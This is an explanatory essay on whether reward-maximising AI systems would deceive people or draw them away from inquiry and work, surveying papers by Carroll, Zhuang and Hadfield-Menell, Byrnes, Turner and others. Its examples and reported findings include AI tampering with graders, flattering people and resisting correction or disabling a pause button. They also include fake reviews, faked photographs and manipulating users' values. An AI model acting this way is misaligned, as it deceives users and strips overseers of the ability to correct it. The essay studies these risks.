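The job applicant with the invented qualification tells the lie in person, but a system can also mislead other people on its user's behalf. Suppose an assistant writes fake reviews for a restaurant in the style of delighted customers. More people come, the restaurant earns more, and the owner is happier and better regarded in her town. If the assistant never mentions the reviews, it deceives the owner as well as the diners, since she will think people came for her cooking.

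The owner's gain is real, as the applicant's was, so better measurement wouldn't prevent the fraud. If the false reviews fill the tables as well as better cooking would, the owner also has less reason to learn to cook better, so deceiving the diners can draw her away from her work.

However, most people dislike thinking of themselves as cheats, and the owner may lose her customers and some of her friends if a fraud comes to light. These harms lower her score, and the assistant weighs them in the same way as the harms of lying to her. It will avoid frauds that somebody is likely to expose and keep the ones that nobody will. A machine that values each person as a mother values every child, which is Hibbard's idea, would also count the diners' losses. It would stop the false reviews if the diners lost more than the owner gained. It might not stop them if people enjoy a mediocre dinner more when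 they believe that everyone else loved it.

### What the score leaves out

People can lose inquiry and work without anyone deceiving them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose score counts only some of the features of the world that the person it works for cares about. All the features draw on the same limited resources. If the robot eventually settles on a final state, every feature missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could score higher by giving up a little of that feature and spending the resources on one that counts.

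Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. They put only revenue and engagement into the score, partly because community well-being is so hard to measure. To represent users' limited attention, the model requires the squares of the four quantities to add up to no more than 100. Suppose that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and variety and well-being at 7 each, a total of 16, and that nothing can fall below zero. As it shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, it can pass through a point where all four stand at 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. The score keeps rising beyond that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is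 then about 14, less than at the start.

The same would happen to a person if the four quantities were comfort, company, knowledge and achievement, and the score included only comfort and company. The person would be glad of the help for a while, so a trial that ended halfway would look like a great success.

How bad the final state can get depends on whether the goods can make up for one another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that a good left out of the objective can fall far enough, if and only if no extreme quantity of one good can compensate for the extreme loss of another. A hedonist may think that enough pleasure can make up for any amount of ignorance, in which case the proof does not guarantee disaster. Many objective-list theorists would deny that pleasure can do this.

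The more serious doubt is whether the goods compete. In the model, cutting back on anything the score omits always frees resources for something it counts. But if learning is a source of reward, as the hopeful view holds, a system that cut back on learning would lose points, so knowledge would survive even though the score didn't mention it. The theorem is therefore most worrying for goods that are neither counted in the score nor useful for raising it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do much better by revising the score at regular intervals as conditions change, even if the robot is otherwise as unhelpful as its current score allows. But the person has to notice what is running low, and may fail to do so if their own knowledge has declined.

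Including work in the score is no safer if the system misunderstands why people work. Marklund and colleagues, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that moves among three situations. An ordinary situation gives a reward of 0, an unpleasant preparation stage gives −1 per step, and the goal that follows gives a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary situation and waits a long time for another chance. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the average wait is 100 steps. An agent that does what the person wants earns a net 19 in each round of about 102 steps, or roughly 0.19 per step.

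If the score wrongly gives preparation +1 per step instead of −1, an agent that completes the whole round earns 21 points in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. An agent that stays in preparation earns a full point at every step, so it will stay there forever. By the person's own standard this is the worst policy available, because it earns −1 per step and never reaches the goal. A person whom a system keeps unemployed so that they go on scrolling through job advertisements is in the same position.

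A system could easily pick up this mistake from watching people. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste, or may dislike vegetables and want to be healthy. Common methods of learning from choices assume that a choice reflects how rewarding each option is in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove, for a simple model of choice, that if people also weigh what an option will lead to, these methods treat the expected future benefit as if it were the reward, even with unlimited data. This error is harmful when a goal is valuable but rarely available and the steps towards it are unpleasant but easy to repeat, as in many careers.

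A system whose score leaves out work may let work disappear, while one that counts work as an end in itself may keep people doing useless tasks. Anyone who predicts that reward maximisers will draw people away from work therefore has to say which score they mean.

### Whether a better-scoring state is within reach

Under the theorem about influence, influencing a person increases reward if the system can move them into a state that scores better, but mathematics can't establish whether a real system can do that. Carroll and colleagues assume that each cognitive state in their model is reachable under some policy, and they present their examples as proofs that failures can exist, without claiming that such failures are common. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, while a real system has to discover how to change a person and may never try the right thing. Nobody knows whether an assistant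 could make a committed scientist content with a life of games, or how much unhappiness it would cause in trying.

People who expect that a reward-maximising AI could deceive people and draw them away from inquiry and work usually argue from the growing capability of AI systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this idea precise. It considers a consequentialist objective, which judges a system only by the outcomes it brings about and may be an imperfect copy of what the designer wants. The paper then compares two baselines. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal would do everything it could to bring about some strange state of the world, probably at the expense of nearly everything people care about.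 The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between these two baselines.

They conclude that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. The danger comes from competence, since simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. To avoid catastrophe, designers would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what they want. When the objective is learned from people's choices, the number of recorded choices limits how much of this information the system can receive.

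A system that maximises human reward has an objective of this kind, because it evaluates everything by what the person ends up receiving. The result would apply even if the system had learned the person's reward function exactly, as long as that function is only a rough copy of what people want from their lives, as the case of the addictive drug suggests. It would not apply in the same way to a system that evaluates actions directly, such as one that learns to imitate people. Hibbard's request that machines leave people alone when they want to be left alone is also a direct judgement about actions, and a designer could add a similar ban on lying. The system would then no longer be a pure reward maximiser, which is the kind of system the pessimists' claim is about.

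The result is a warning about extremes and doesn't show where present systems stand. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flaws in their objectives have been benign, and that designers could usually fix the objective. They also prove that limiting a system's capability by the right amount leads to actually valuable outcomes, much as the content recommender did good until it passed the halfway point. But the right amount is hard to find if capability keeps growing. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that, if the years since 2018 are any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

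Greater capability doesn't settle whether the system would draw people away from inquiry and work, however, because it raises both of the averages in the theorem. A system that is better at talking the doctoral student out of her research is presumably also better at finding her a problem she can solve, explaining the step she has missed and introducing her to the few people who care about it. Her days as a scientist might then average 9 instead of 6. The system would draw her away only if its ability to make idleness rewarding grew faster than its ability to make research rewarding.

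## The view that the outcome depends on how reward is scored

Some people think the answer to Butlin's question depends on how the designer chooses to score reward. A doctoral student who still loves her research would be appalled to learn that her AI assistant was talking her out of it, but a year later, contented and idle, she might be grateful. Whether the assistant served her well depends on which of these reactions its score uses, and the designer has to decide that before the assistant can maximise anything. On this view, the same system, with the same abilities, may be honest or manipulative, and may help her research or undermine it, depending on whose evaluation counts, when they give it and how far ahead the system looks.

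### How far ahead the system looks

Researchers used to give conflicting advice about how long the horizon should be. Some wanted to keep it short, so that a system would have no reason to change people to get more reward later. Others gave examples in which a system that looks only one step ahead still gains by influencing people, and work on YouTube's recommendations suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of bad influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that lengthening the horizon has several effects at once.

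Planning over more conversations makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes at least twenty conversations to talk the student out of her research, a system that plans over ten can never complete the plan in training and so never receives the reward for it. The same limit rules out good influence that takes many steps, such as teaching somebody a difficult subject. An assistant that plans only to the end of one conversation will therefore be poor at both manipulation and tutoring.

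A longer horizon also leaves more time for the gains from influencing a person to outweigh the losses, as with Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories. The losses include time that the system could have spent pleasing the person.

However, a longer horizon can also bring the harm into the score, as in a clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accurate headline earns a news site 5 points per visit and a misleading one earns 8, but a reader who falls for the misleading one stops trusting the site, and every later visit earns only 1. A system that counts a single visit chooses the misleading headline. A system that counts two visits starts with the accurate one, because misleading the reader on the second visit earns 5 + 8 = 13, while doing so on the first earns 8 + 1 = 9. If it makes a new two-visit plan before every visit, it postpones the misleading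 headline forever. But if the scoring has a fixed end date, it shows the misleading headline on the last visit.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. With a longer horizon, this kind of deception disappears, but converting Bob then increases reward, and there is no reason to expect any one horizon to be safe against every kind of influence. It is also often hard to tell what a system's actual horizon is.

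Adjusting the horizon can't separate good influence from bad either. A horizon short enough to protect Bob would also leave the system with no incentive to get anyone through their first unpleasant weeks of Greek.

### Which version of the person does the scoring

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation is scored when a person's values can change. In the table, the "natural" course of someone's values is how those values would have developed if the system had done nothing.

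| Objective | What the system maximises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, as the person judges it at that moment | It pays to turn people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The whole period, as the person judges it at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so nearly any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | The whole period, as the person would have judged it at the start | It can lock in early values or make the later person miserable |
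| Natural shifts reward | Each moment, as the person would have judged it on the natural course | It gives up on improving values beyond that course, and can still push people away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that keep values on their natural course | It often permits little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The next moment only | It encourages clickbait and makes the system less capable |
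| Privileged reward | The whole period, judged by one set of values that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the values, and pursuing them can still lead the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no version of the person ranks below inaction | It often permits only inaction |

Several of these ways of scoring reward resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, comes closer to final reward, because the judges see finished replies. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why chatbots flatter people and hide information, since a model can be rated higher by persuading the judge. In Bob's case, a single exposure to conspiracy theories leads him to rate that exposure at +100. His earlier rating of −100 never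 enters the score, so a system trained on final reward scores higher by converting him, even with a horizon of one step. By the same reasoning, a lie doesn't lower the system's score as long as the person still believes it when they give their verdict.

Initial reward scores a system by the preferences a person had at the start, so the system seems to have nothing to gain from changing them. It would protect the doctoral student if her assistant had learned what she cared about in her first week. But it also holds people to bad starting preferences. A therapy chatbot that learned the preferences of a patient with unhealthy patterns of thought would go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start and later lost his belief by chance, the system would convert him back. Relearning his preferences every few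 months wouldn't necessarily help, because if he still believed, he would ask for more of the same.

Scoring reward by a person's original values can also make that person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. He isn't pursuing the ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life. Judged by his original ambition, the best policy is to get him to write and then encourage him forever, even though this changes the values the system is supposed to follow. As a poet he rates every step at −10, so after thirty steps his total would be −300 by his new standards. With different numbers, the total could be arbitrarily low.

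Two of the other objectives fail in Derek's case for the same reason. Natural shifts reward also scores his life by his ambition, because he would keep it if the assistant did nothing, and this leads the assistant to push him into poetry. Privileged reward does the same if the designers decide that his ambition is the correct standard.

An objective-list theorist could say that this part of Derek's life went well because he achieved something difficult, even though he hated it. A hedonist would say that the assistant ruined him. The example goes against the worry that AI will draw people away from valued activities, because here the assistant keeps Derek at his work when he would be happier without it. But the objective doesn't require the assistant to be honest. If Derek were about to give up, lying to him about how much critics admired his last book would raise the assistant's score.

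### Giving every version a veto

The last row of the table avoids choosing between the versions of a person by consulting all of them. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every set of values that the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing:

expected reward of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction, judged by θ, for every θ

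Here θ stands for one of the person's possible cognitive states, including states the system could produce but never does. If several policies pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be made better for any version of the person without becoming worse for another.

Under the rule, a policy that changes someone can pass if the person would welcome it both before and after the change. But Bob, before his conversion, rates any exposure to conspiracy theories as worse than none, so the only policy that passes is to leave him alone. The scores would be the same if he hated his first Greek lesson but would love the rest, so his teacher would have to leave him alone too. The rule therefore blocks education as well as manipulation whenever the person, before any change, would object to the whole course.

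The rule becomes harder to satisfy as systems become more capable, because actions must satisfy every version of the person that the system could bring about. A more persuasive system could bring about more versions, including strange ones that nobody would want to consult. *Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always passes the test and that the rule would probably recommend it often in real life. Carroll and colleagues agree that the rule is conservative, but add that if no action is clearly good, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

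It is also unclear what inaction means. For a new tutoring program, it might mean staying switched off, but if an assistant already manages someone's calendar, finances and correspondence, suddenly stopping would be a drastic intervention. Carroll and colleagues admit that their baseline is hard to define in practice, and that their framework doesn't let people state directly how they would like to be influenced. They suspect there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because, even without one, people regularly help one another in ways both sides find acceptable.

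### Rewards from the world

All eight objectives assume that the system can find out how a person evaluates things. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose a different source for the score. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a system's answer without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it. A system scored this way can't discover anything better than the expert can appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. These can still come from people. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

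Scoring reward by later results would remove some of the incentive to deceive. An assistant scored on next year's profits gains nothing by praising a weak business plan. This kind of scoring could also support learning. Silver and Sutton suggest using exam results as the reward for an assistant that teaches a language. They expect their agents to work over months or years, and to take steps that bring no immediate benefit if those steps help in the long run.

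No single signal would do for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a way of combining several. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter. A neural network turns the goal into a number calculated from signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the agent learns to raise that number. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the calculation. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimising on two levels, with the user's feedback as the goal on the higher level and the measured signals on the lower one.

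Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to align AI systems of this kind, replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He points out that an agent could raise the fitness number by forcing the user to exercise forever on pain of death, or by attaching their step counter to a paint shaker. If the calculation counts drugged sleep as sleep, the agent could drug the user. An assistant could likewise raise exam results by helping a student cheat, which would deceive the examiners and leave the student ignorant.

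Silver and Sutton can answer that no user would be satisfied with a step counter strapped to a paint shaker, so user feedback at the higher level would correct the mistake. This works only while the feedback is honest and freely given. Reported satisfaction is also a measured reward, and the system can raise it by flattering users, hiding what went wrong or gradually lowering their expectations. Even in a language course, a learner who has never spoken to a native speaker might be very satisfied with poor Spanish.

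Byrnes also worries that the system could prevent people from correcting it. Engineers normally train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward if they dislike the result. When a program playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting points, they could edit the game or the reward. Byrnes expects this method to work well for some time, but a system that is good enough at planning will treat correction as an obstacle and may hide its intentions so that nobody thinks to correct it. In the fitness case, the agent has a reason to stop the user from switching it off or changing its goals.

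How much weight this deserves depends on the system's motives. Byrnes argues that language models often act kindly because they begin by imitating human text, but that an agent that learns from experience doesn't begin that way. If it sees a man queuing for ice cream, it learns what queues lead to, but it doesn't start wanting to queue. In the same way, it could learn what makes people happy without caring about their happiness. Somebody would have to write a reward function that makes it care, and Byrnes claims that nobody, himself included, knows how. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes part of the difficulty to engineers writing such functions in code rather than natural language. Silver and Sutton's network partly addresses this, since it could take the user's conversation as input, but its output is still a number for the agent to raise.

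### Whether a trained system pursues its score

The objections to Silver and Sutton's plan mostly assume that a system will pursue whatever number its training rewards. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that this normally happens. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat what it was doing when a reward arrived. Suppose that engineers press a reward button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. The robot was spotting litter and picking it up, so training strengthens those habits. It need not be thinking about the button. If the walls are blue, nobody expects the robot to pursue blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to pursue reward.

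The robot may later become clever enough to understand that it could press the button itself. By then it cares about litter, and it can predict that pressing the button would make it care about pressing buttons instead, so it has a reason not to press it. Turner thinks this is why most people don't try to stimulate their own reward systems directly.

Turner disputes the objection that, because training favours the systems with the highest scores, it should produce systems that aim at high scores. Natural selection favoured people with many descendants, but people don't aim above all at having as many descendants as possible. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the goal or, if the goal is the only red object in the room, reaching red objects. Certain learning methods provably end with the highest-scoring policy,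 but Turner argues that the proofs don't apply here because they require a learner that tries everything. Such a learner would have to sample every addictive drug, and a robot that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

If Turner is right, the answer to Butlin's question depends on what a system was doing when it was rewarded. An assistant that earned its ratings with clear explanations might go on explaining things clearly even to users who would rather be flattered. One that earned them with praise might go on praising bad drafts, even when a novelist wants the truth and gives it low ratings for the praise. Turner's view would also weaken the optimists' argument that a system would withhold the answer to a puzzle so that the person could learn. That argument depends on the system calculating what will reward the person most, which a system with a handful of trained habits may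 not do.

Turner acknowledged from the start that some people care about reward for its own sake and that AI systems might come to care about it weakly. Turner also wrote that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because they are useful in all of them. The essay didn't analyse systems that begin as language models, and in 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without a model that predicts the results of its actions. Silver and Sutton's agents would have such a model, which would also predict reward. Even so, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a March 2024 essay, Turner blamed the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers for thousands of hours misspent proving theorems about AI systems that seek power.

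Later evidence has been less favourable to Turner's position. In 2025 and 2026 developers and outside researchers reported AI models that tampered with the tests that graded them, or did only what an automatic check would accept, and some of the models reasoned explicitly about what a grader would look for. Byrnes said in April 2025 that such behaviour was still limited but was growing as more of a model's abilities came from rewarding performance. These reports fit the exceptions better than the main argument. Mathematics, programming and essay-writing pose very different problems, but a model trained on them is graded each time, and language models already have a concept of a grader.

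These reports don't settle the matter, because Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Somebody who wanted only reward would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza over the pizza itself. A model that cheats on a programming test might have that preference, or might only have a strong habit of making tests pass. The two kinds of model could behave alike in training and differently afterwards. The habit would do little harm in a conversation without a test, but a system that wanted reward would look for new ways to get it, including through the user. The evidence makes it unsafe to assume that a trained system will ignore its score, but it doesn't show that the system will pursue the score everywhere.

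### Limits on how a system may change someone

A designer can restrict what the system may do to raise its score instead of looking for a better score. *Constructive Alignment* still has the system try to improve a person's estimated well-being, but only through policies that stay within five limits. The system must not create too much conflict among the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. The person must be able to endorse the outcome when they look back. The system may change their preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed, and it may not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate. The less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

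The limit on beliefs deals directly with deception. Suppose a novelist gives her draft a 30% chance of finding a publisher, but the evidence supports 20%. The system may leave her estimate alone or bring it closer to 20%, but it may not encourage her to believe 60%. It doesn't have to correct her, so it could still benefit from a mistake she made by herself. As written, the rule also covers only the user's beliefs, so it wouldn't protect diners who read fake reviews of a restaurant.

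The limit on influence is the main protection for valued activities. It compares the person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Suppose a man would want to read for 60 minutes an evening without the system, but with it he wants to read for 55 minutes in the first week, 50 in the second and 45 in the third. The gaps are 5, 10 and 15 minutes, 30 in total. The system breaks the rule if any gap exceeds the weekly maximum or the total exceeds the overall budget. A system that fed him ever shorter videos would soon hit one of these limits.

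The same budget would stop a system from persuading a man who never reads to start reading for an hour a night. *Constructive Alignment* suggests using a different baseline in such cases, so that an educational program might be allowed as much influence as a human tutor. The result therefore depends on the choice of baseline, which the paper leaves open, along with the size of the budget and how to measure a preference. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's current course involves harm, such as addiction.

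The requirement that people endorse the outcome is weaker than it sounds, because they judge it after the process may have changed them. A former doctoral student who has lost interest in research may wholeheartedly endorse her idleness. Her protection then depends on the budget on influence being set low enough.

### Flourishing as the aim

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want designers to aim directly at human flourishing, which they define as a broad and disputed set of goods that includes health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as happiness. They observe that people often prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding, so a system that learns from people's preferences may serve them badly.

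Laukkonen and colleagues' most useful suggestion for inquiry and work is to give an assistant credit for helping someone finish a task while building the skills they need to do it alone later. A shop owner's assistant could raise that score by teaching her to check her own accounts, and would gain nothing by making her dependent on it. The score is hard to fake because it depends on whether she can do the accounts without help. The researchers also propose quicker proxies, including people's sense of their own competence, but an assistant could raise that with praise. They note that existing tests of flourishing mostly look at single questions and answers, which can't show whether a system supports a person's growth or makes them dependent. That would take studies that follow people over time.

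They are less definite about deception. They want AI systems to avoid flattery and distortion, among other failures. But they also want training to represent the tension between honesty and comfort and adjust to the user's situation, and a system trained this way might sometimes choose a comforting falsehood. A flat prohibition on deception would be safer, though it might leave some grieving users worse off.

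Aiming at flourishing also raises the question of who defines it. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that steering people towards the makers' idea of a good life would be paternalistic, so they want users and communities to choose their own goals. Some people may choose a system that only follows instructions. That respects their wishes but removes the protection the proposal was meant to provide, and the people who most want flattery may be the most likely to make that choice.

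### Human power as the aim

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid the question of what people want. Their system tries to increase people's power, which they define roughly as how many goals a person can freely choose to reach, and how reliably, given what they know and how well they reason. With a common choice of settings, one person's power is

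power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is the chance that the person would reach a particular goal if they tried. Squaring the chances makes one reliable option worth more than several doubtful ones.

Suppose a woman could try to become a nurse, try to become a historian or do neither, and these are the only goals. If each attempt would succeed half the time, and she can always do neither, her power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25 + 1), or about 0.58. If teaching raised both chances to 0.8, her power would be log₂(0.64 + 0.64 + 1), or about 1.19. The system gains by teaching her both subjects, without having to guess which career she prefers. It gains nothing by changing her preference, since every goal counts the same whichever she prefers. This removes the incentive to convert Bob.

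To test the idea, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door kept a person from reaching a goal. The robot didn't know what the goal was. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. This shows that cooperative behaviour can come from the objective alone, but the test had only one simulated person and gave the robot no opportunity for persuasion.

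The measure doesn't rule out deception. Heitzig and Potham expect that the system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. For example, it might let villagers believe that all their neighbours are saving water, because they would waste it if they knew the truth. They aren't sure that this would be undesirable, but they suggest a penalty that grows with the gap between how people expect one another to behave and what the system predicts. The penalty covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so the novelist's belief about her draft would need a separate rule.

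They guard against some of the other dangers. The system chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one, which limits the damage if the formula omits something important. Their formula also heavily penalises taking away a person's last remaining choice, however much power others would gain. But a system that estimates it is very useful might disable its own pause button, because people would have less power while it was paused.

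Heitzig and Potham think the system would teach people useful skills, but they describe this as an intuition and their experiment didn't test it. This may be wrong, because if a machine will write any history book the woman asks for, she can get one without knowing any history, and the formula may count that as power. They suggest making the system assume that it might one day start to act at random, or even against people's power. Suppose it assumes a 10% chance of being useless to her, and that she could write the book alone with a chance of 0.8 if it had taught her and 0 if it hadn't. Her overall chance of getting the book is then 0.98 with teaching and 0.90 without. This gives the system a weak reason to teach her, which disappears if it assumes that it will never fail. The formula also gives the same score whether she writes the book or never opens one, because it counts only what she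 is able to do.

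## Whether illusions count as reward

An AI system has much less reason to deceive the person it serves if illusions don't raise its score. Suppose a retired man can no longer visit the orchard he planted, so an assistant looks after it and sends him a photograph every morning. One winter, frost kills the trees. The assistant has to replant the orchard if the man's reward depends on the trees themselves, but if it depends on what he sees and believes, faked photographs of blossom work just as well and take almost no effort.

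Butlin bases part of his hopeful argument on the assumption that people need real friends to get high levels of social reward. His three reasons for pessimism make assumptions like this one less secure.

### Where the learner ends

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that in animals and robots, the reinforcement learning agent is only the component that learns from reward, and its environment includes the rest of the animal. He rejects the usual picture, which would treat the whole film viewer as the agent and the rest of the world as the environment. In his account, the "critic", which turns events into a number for the agent to learn from, is part of the animal's nervous system, and the agent's actions can be internal, such as releasing a hormone.

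All reward signals therefore arise inside the organism, whatever triggers them. Barto notes that the framework also covers the effects of addictive drugs and electrical brain stimulation. For a learner inside the head, a signal from an electrode counts as much as one from finding fruit. Butlin concludes that, on this view, brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. Bostrom's machine that puts electrodes into people's pleasure centres would then have interpreted its goal correctly.

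But Barto distinguishes rewards from reward signals, so a designer could accept everything he says about the learner and still instruct an AI system to count only the rewarding events, not the signals.

De Font-Reaulx defends the view that reward signals are evidence of a deeper value, which gives a reason not to count illusions as reward. On this view, an artificially produced reward signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. People can discount an illusion once they know where it comes from, and a rational learner wouldn't deliberately mislead itself by stimulating its own brain. This explains what is wrong with the faked photographs of blossom, which give the man evidence of an orchard that no longer exists. But he can discount them only if he knows they are fake, and the assistant has a strong reason to hide this.

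### Counting only real events

If the assistant's score counts living trees, a faked photograph of trees doesn't raise it. It is harder to score the real thing in this way for the innate rewards in Butlin's definition. He points out that people don't perceive reward itself, but infer how rewarding something is from stimuli they can perceive and then generate the signal internally. For example, people can't see loyalty and have to infer it from signs such as a smile or a warm voice, which can have other causes.

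It is unclear whether an illusion counts as reward, because it is unclear which events the brain is innately disposed to value. If it values warm voices and smiling faces, an artificial companion that has them supplies the real reward, even though the person has no friend, but if it values friendship, the companion supplies only an imitation. It would be hard for an AI to infer which is right from people's past behaviour, because until recently nearly every warm voice belonged to a person. Praise raises the same problem, since an insincere compliment is as real an event as a sincere one, and the person who hears it may respond in the same way.

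A designer could specify that only sincere praise and real friends count. That would probably be an improvement, but nothing in the idea of a reward function requires this restriction, so the score would include the designer's own judgement about what is good for people.

Lies can also lead to real events. An assistant might falsely tell a lonely man that his neighbour has been asking after him. The man visits, they get on well, and they form a real friendship. Counting only real events as reward would deter the assistant from inventing a neighbour, but not from lying about a real one.

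### Pleasure and reward

A life in the Experience Machine would be highly rewarding if pleasure and reward are the same thing. Butlin notes that this doesn't follow if pleasure is a reward signal or one kind of reward among others.

If pleasure is a signal, a pleasant illusion is like a fire alarm going off without a fire. Someone could feel pleasure all day while experiencing hardly any of the events that normally cause it. An AI would therefore gain as much from the illusion as from the real events if it counted pleasure as reward, but nothing if it counted only the events.

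If pleasure is one kind of reward, a pleasant illusion earns part of the score. Suppose that a visit from a friend is worth 5 for pleasure and 4 for company, while a simulated visit is worth 7 for pleasure and nothing for company. The real visit scores higher, 9 to 7, but a better simulation worth 10 for pleasure would score higher than the real visit. Counting company as a reward therefore favours real visits only until simulated ones become pleasant enough to make up for the lack of company.

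Experiments support the distinction between pleasure and the motivation to seek it. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an online essay that reviews the neuroscience, reports that people who take dopamine-blocking drugs want cocaine and amphetamine less but enjoy them as much as before. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but show no more sign of enjoying it. The essay concludes that people want more than pleasure, so programming an AI to maximise pleasure wouldn't make it safe.

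A reader of the essay made the good reply that a machine could stimulate wanting and learning as well as liking. Because the brain separates these processes, a device that only caused pleasure would leave something out, but it doesn't follow that the missing parts have to come from the real world.

Reward signals may not feel good. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, suggests that a pleasant or unpleasant experience must evaluate something that is happening or that the person imagines, and must help to motivate a response to it. He contrasts this with a simple neural network that processes an input and only afterwards receives a reward, which adjusts the network for next time. The reward makes no difference to how the network processed that input, so it can't have made the input feel good. If something similar can happen in people, a system could raise their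 reward signals and give them strong habits without much enjoyment, and even a hedonist would have reason to reject reward signals as a measure of its success.

### Several reward functions, or none

Butlin is also unsure whether humans have a single reward function for an AI system to learn. Following Nathaniel Daw and John O'Doherty, he thinks the brain has several learning systems, and each may have its own reward function. Barto likewise allows that one organism may contain many learners with separate reward signals.

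An illusion may satisfy one of these systems and not another. Suppose one system rewards sweetness and another rewards the energy in food. An artificially sweetened drink scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, while fruit juice scores 6 on both. An AI that maximises a weighted average of the two will serve the sweetened drink whenever sweetness has more than 60% of the weight. The brain may not contain any such weight for the AI to discover, in which case the designer's choice of weight determines which drink the AI serves.

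Butlin also cites Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield for the possibility that reinforcement learning is a poor model of how people learn values, in which case people may have no reward functions. De Font-Reaulx attributes to them the view that reward comes from achieving goals that people have acquired, and gives the example of wanting one's children to flourish. This view looks safer, since a man whose goal is a living orchard doesn't achieve it by looking at photographs. But his brain still has to judge whether he has achieved it, and can be wrong. De Font-Reaulx objects that people presumably learn their goals, and that this learning needs a target before the goals exist.

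If people have no reward functions, the instruction to maximise human reward has no definite meaning. That would not make existing systems any safer, because they maximise a measured reward such as ratings, and faked photographs can raise the man's ratings whatever is happening in his brain.

### Happiness and low expectations

Reported happiness is an obvious candidate for a measured reward. Some researchers think that it depends less on how much reward people get than on how this compares with what they expected. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define a learner's happiness at any moment as

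happiness = r + γV(new) − V(old)

where r is the reward the learner has just received, V(old) is the total discounted reward it expected beforehand, and V(new) is the total it now expects from the next step onwards. This is the prediction error that dopamine cells seem to signal, with changes in the outlook included. In one of their examples, a woman on a flight gets a free drink just before the pilot announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but her expectations collapse, so she is unhappy.

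Happiness in this sense has two sources, luck and pessimism. Daswani and Leike prove that a learner that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good that world is, because good and bad luck cancel out. They connect this with studies of lottery winners and accident victims, most of which found that people eventually returned to their usual level of happiness.

They also consider how a learner might make itself happier. It could always expect less than the worst possible outcome, so that every step was a pleasant surprise, but it would no longer act sensibly. They suggest asking instead which environment would make a given learner happy. An AI system that maximises someone's reported happiness faces this question, and it can change what the person expects as well as what they get.

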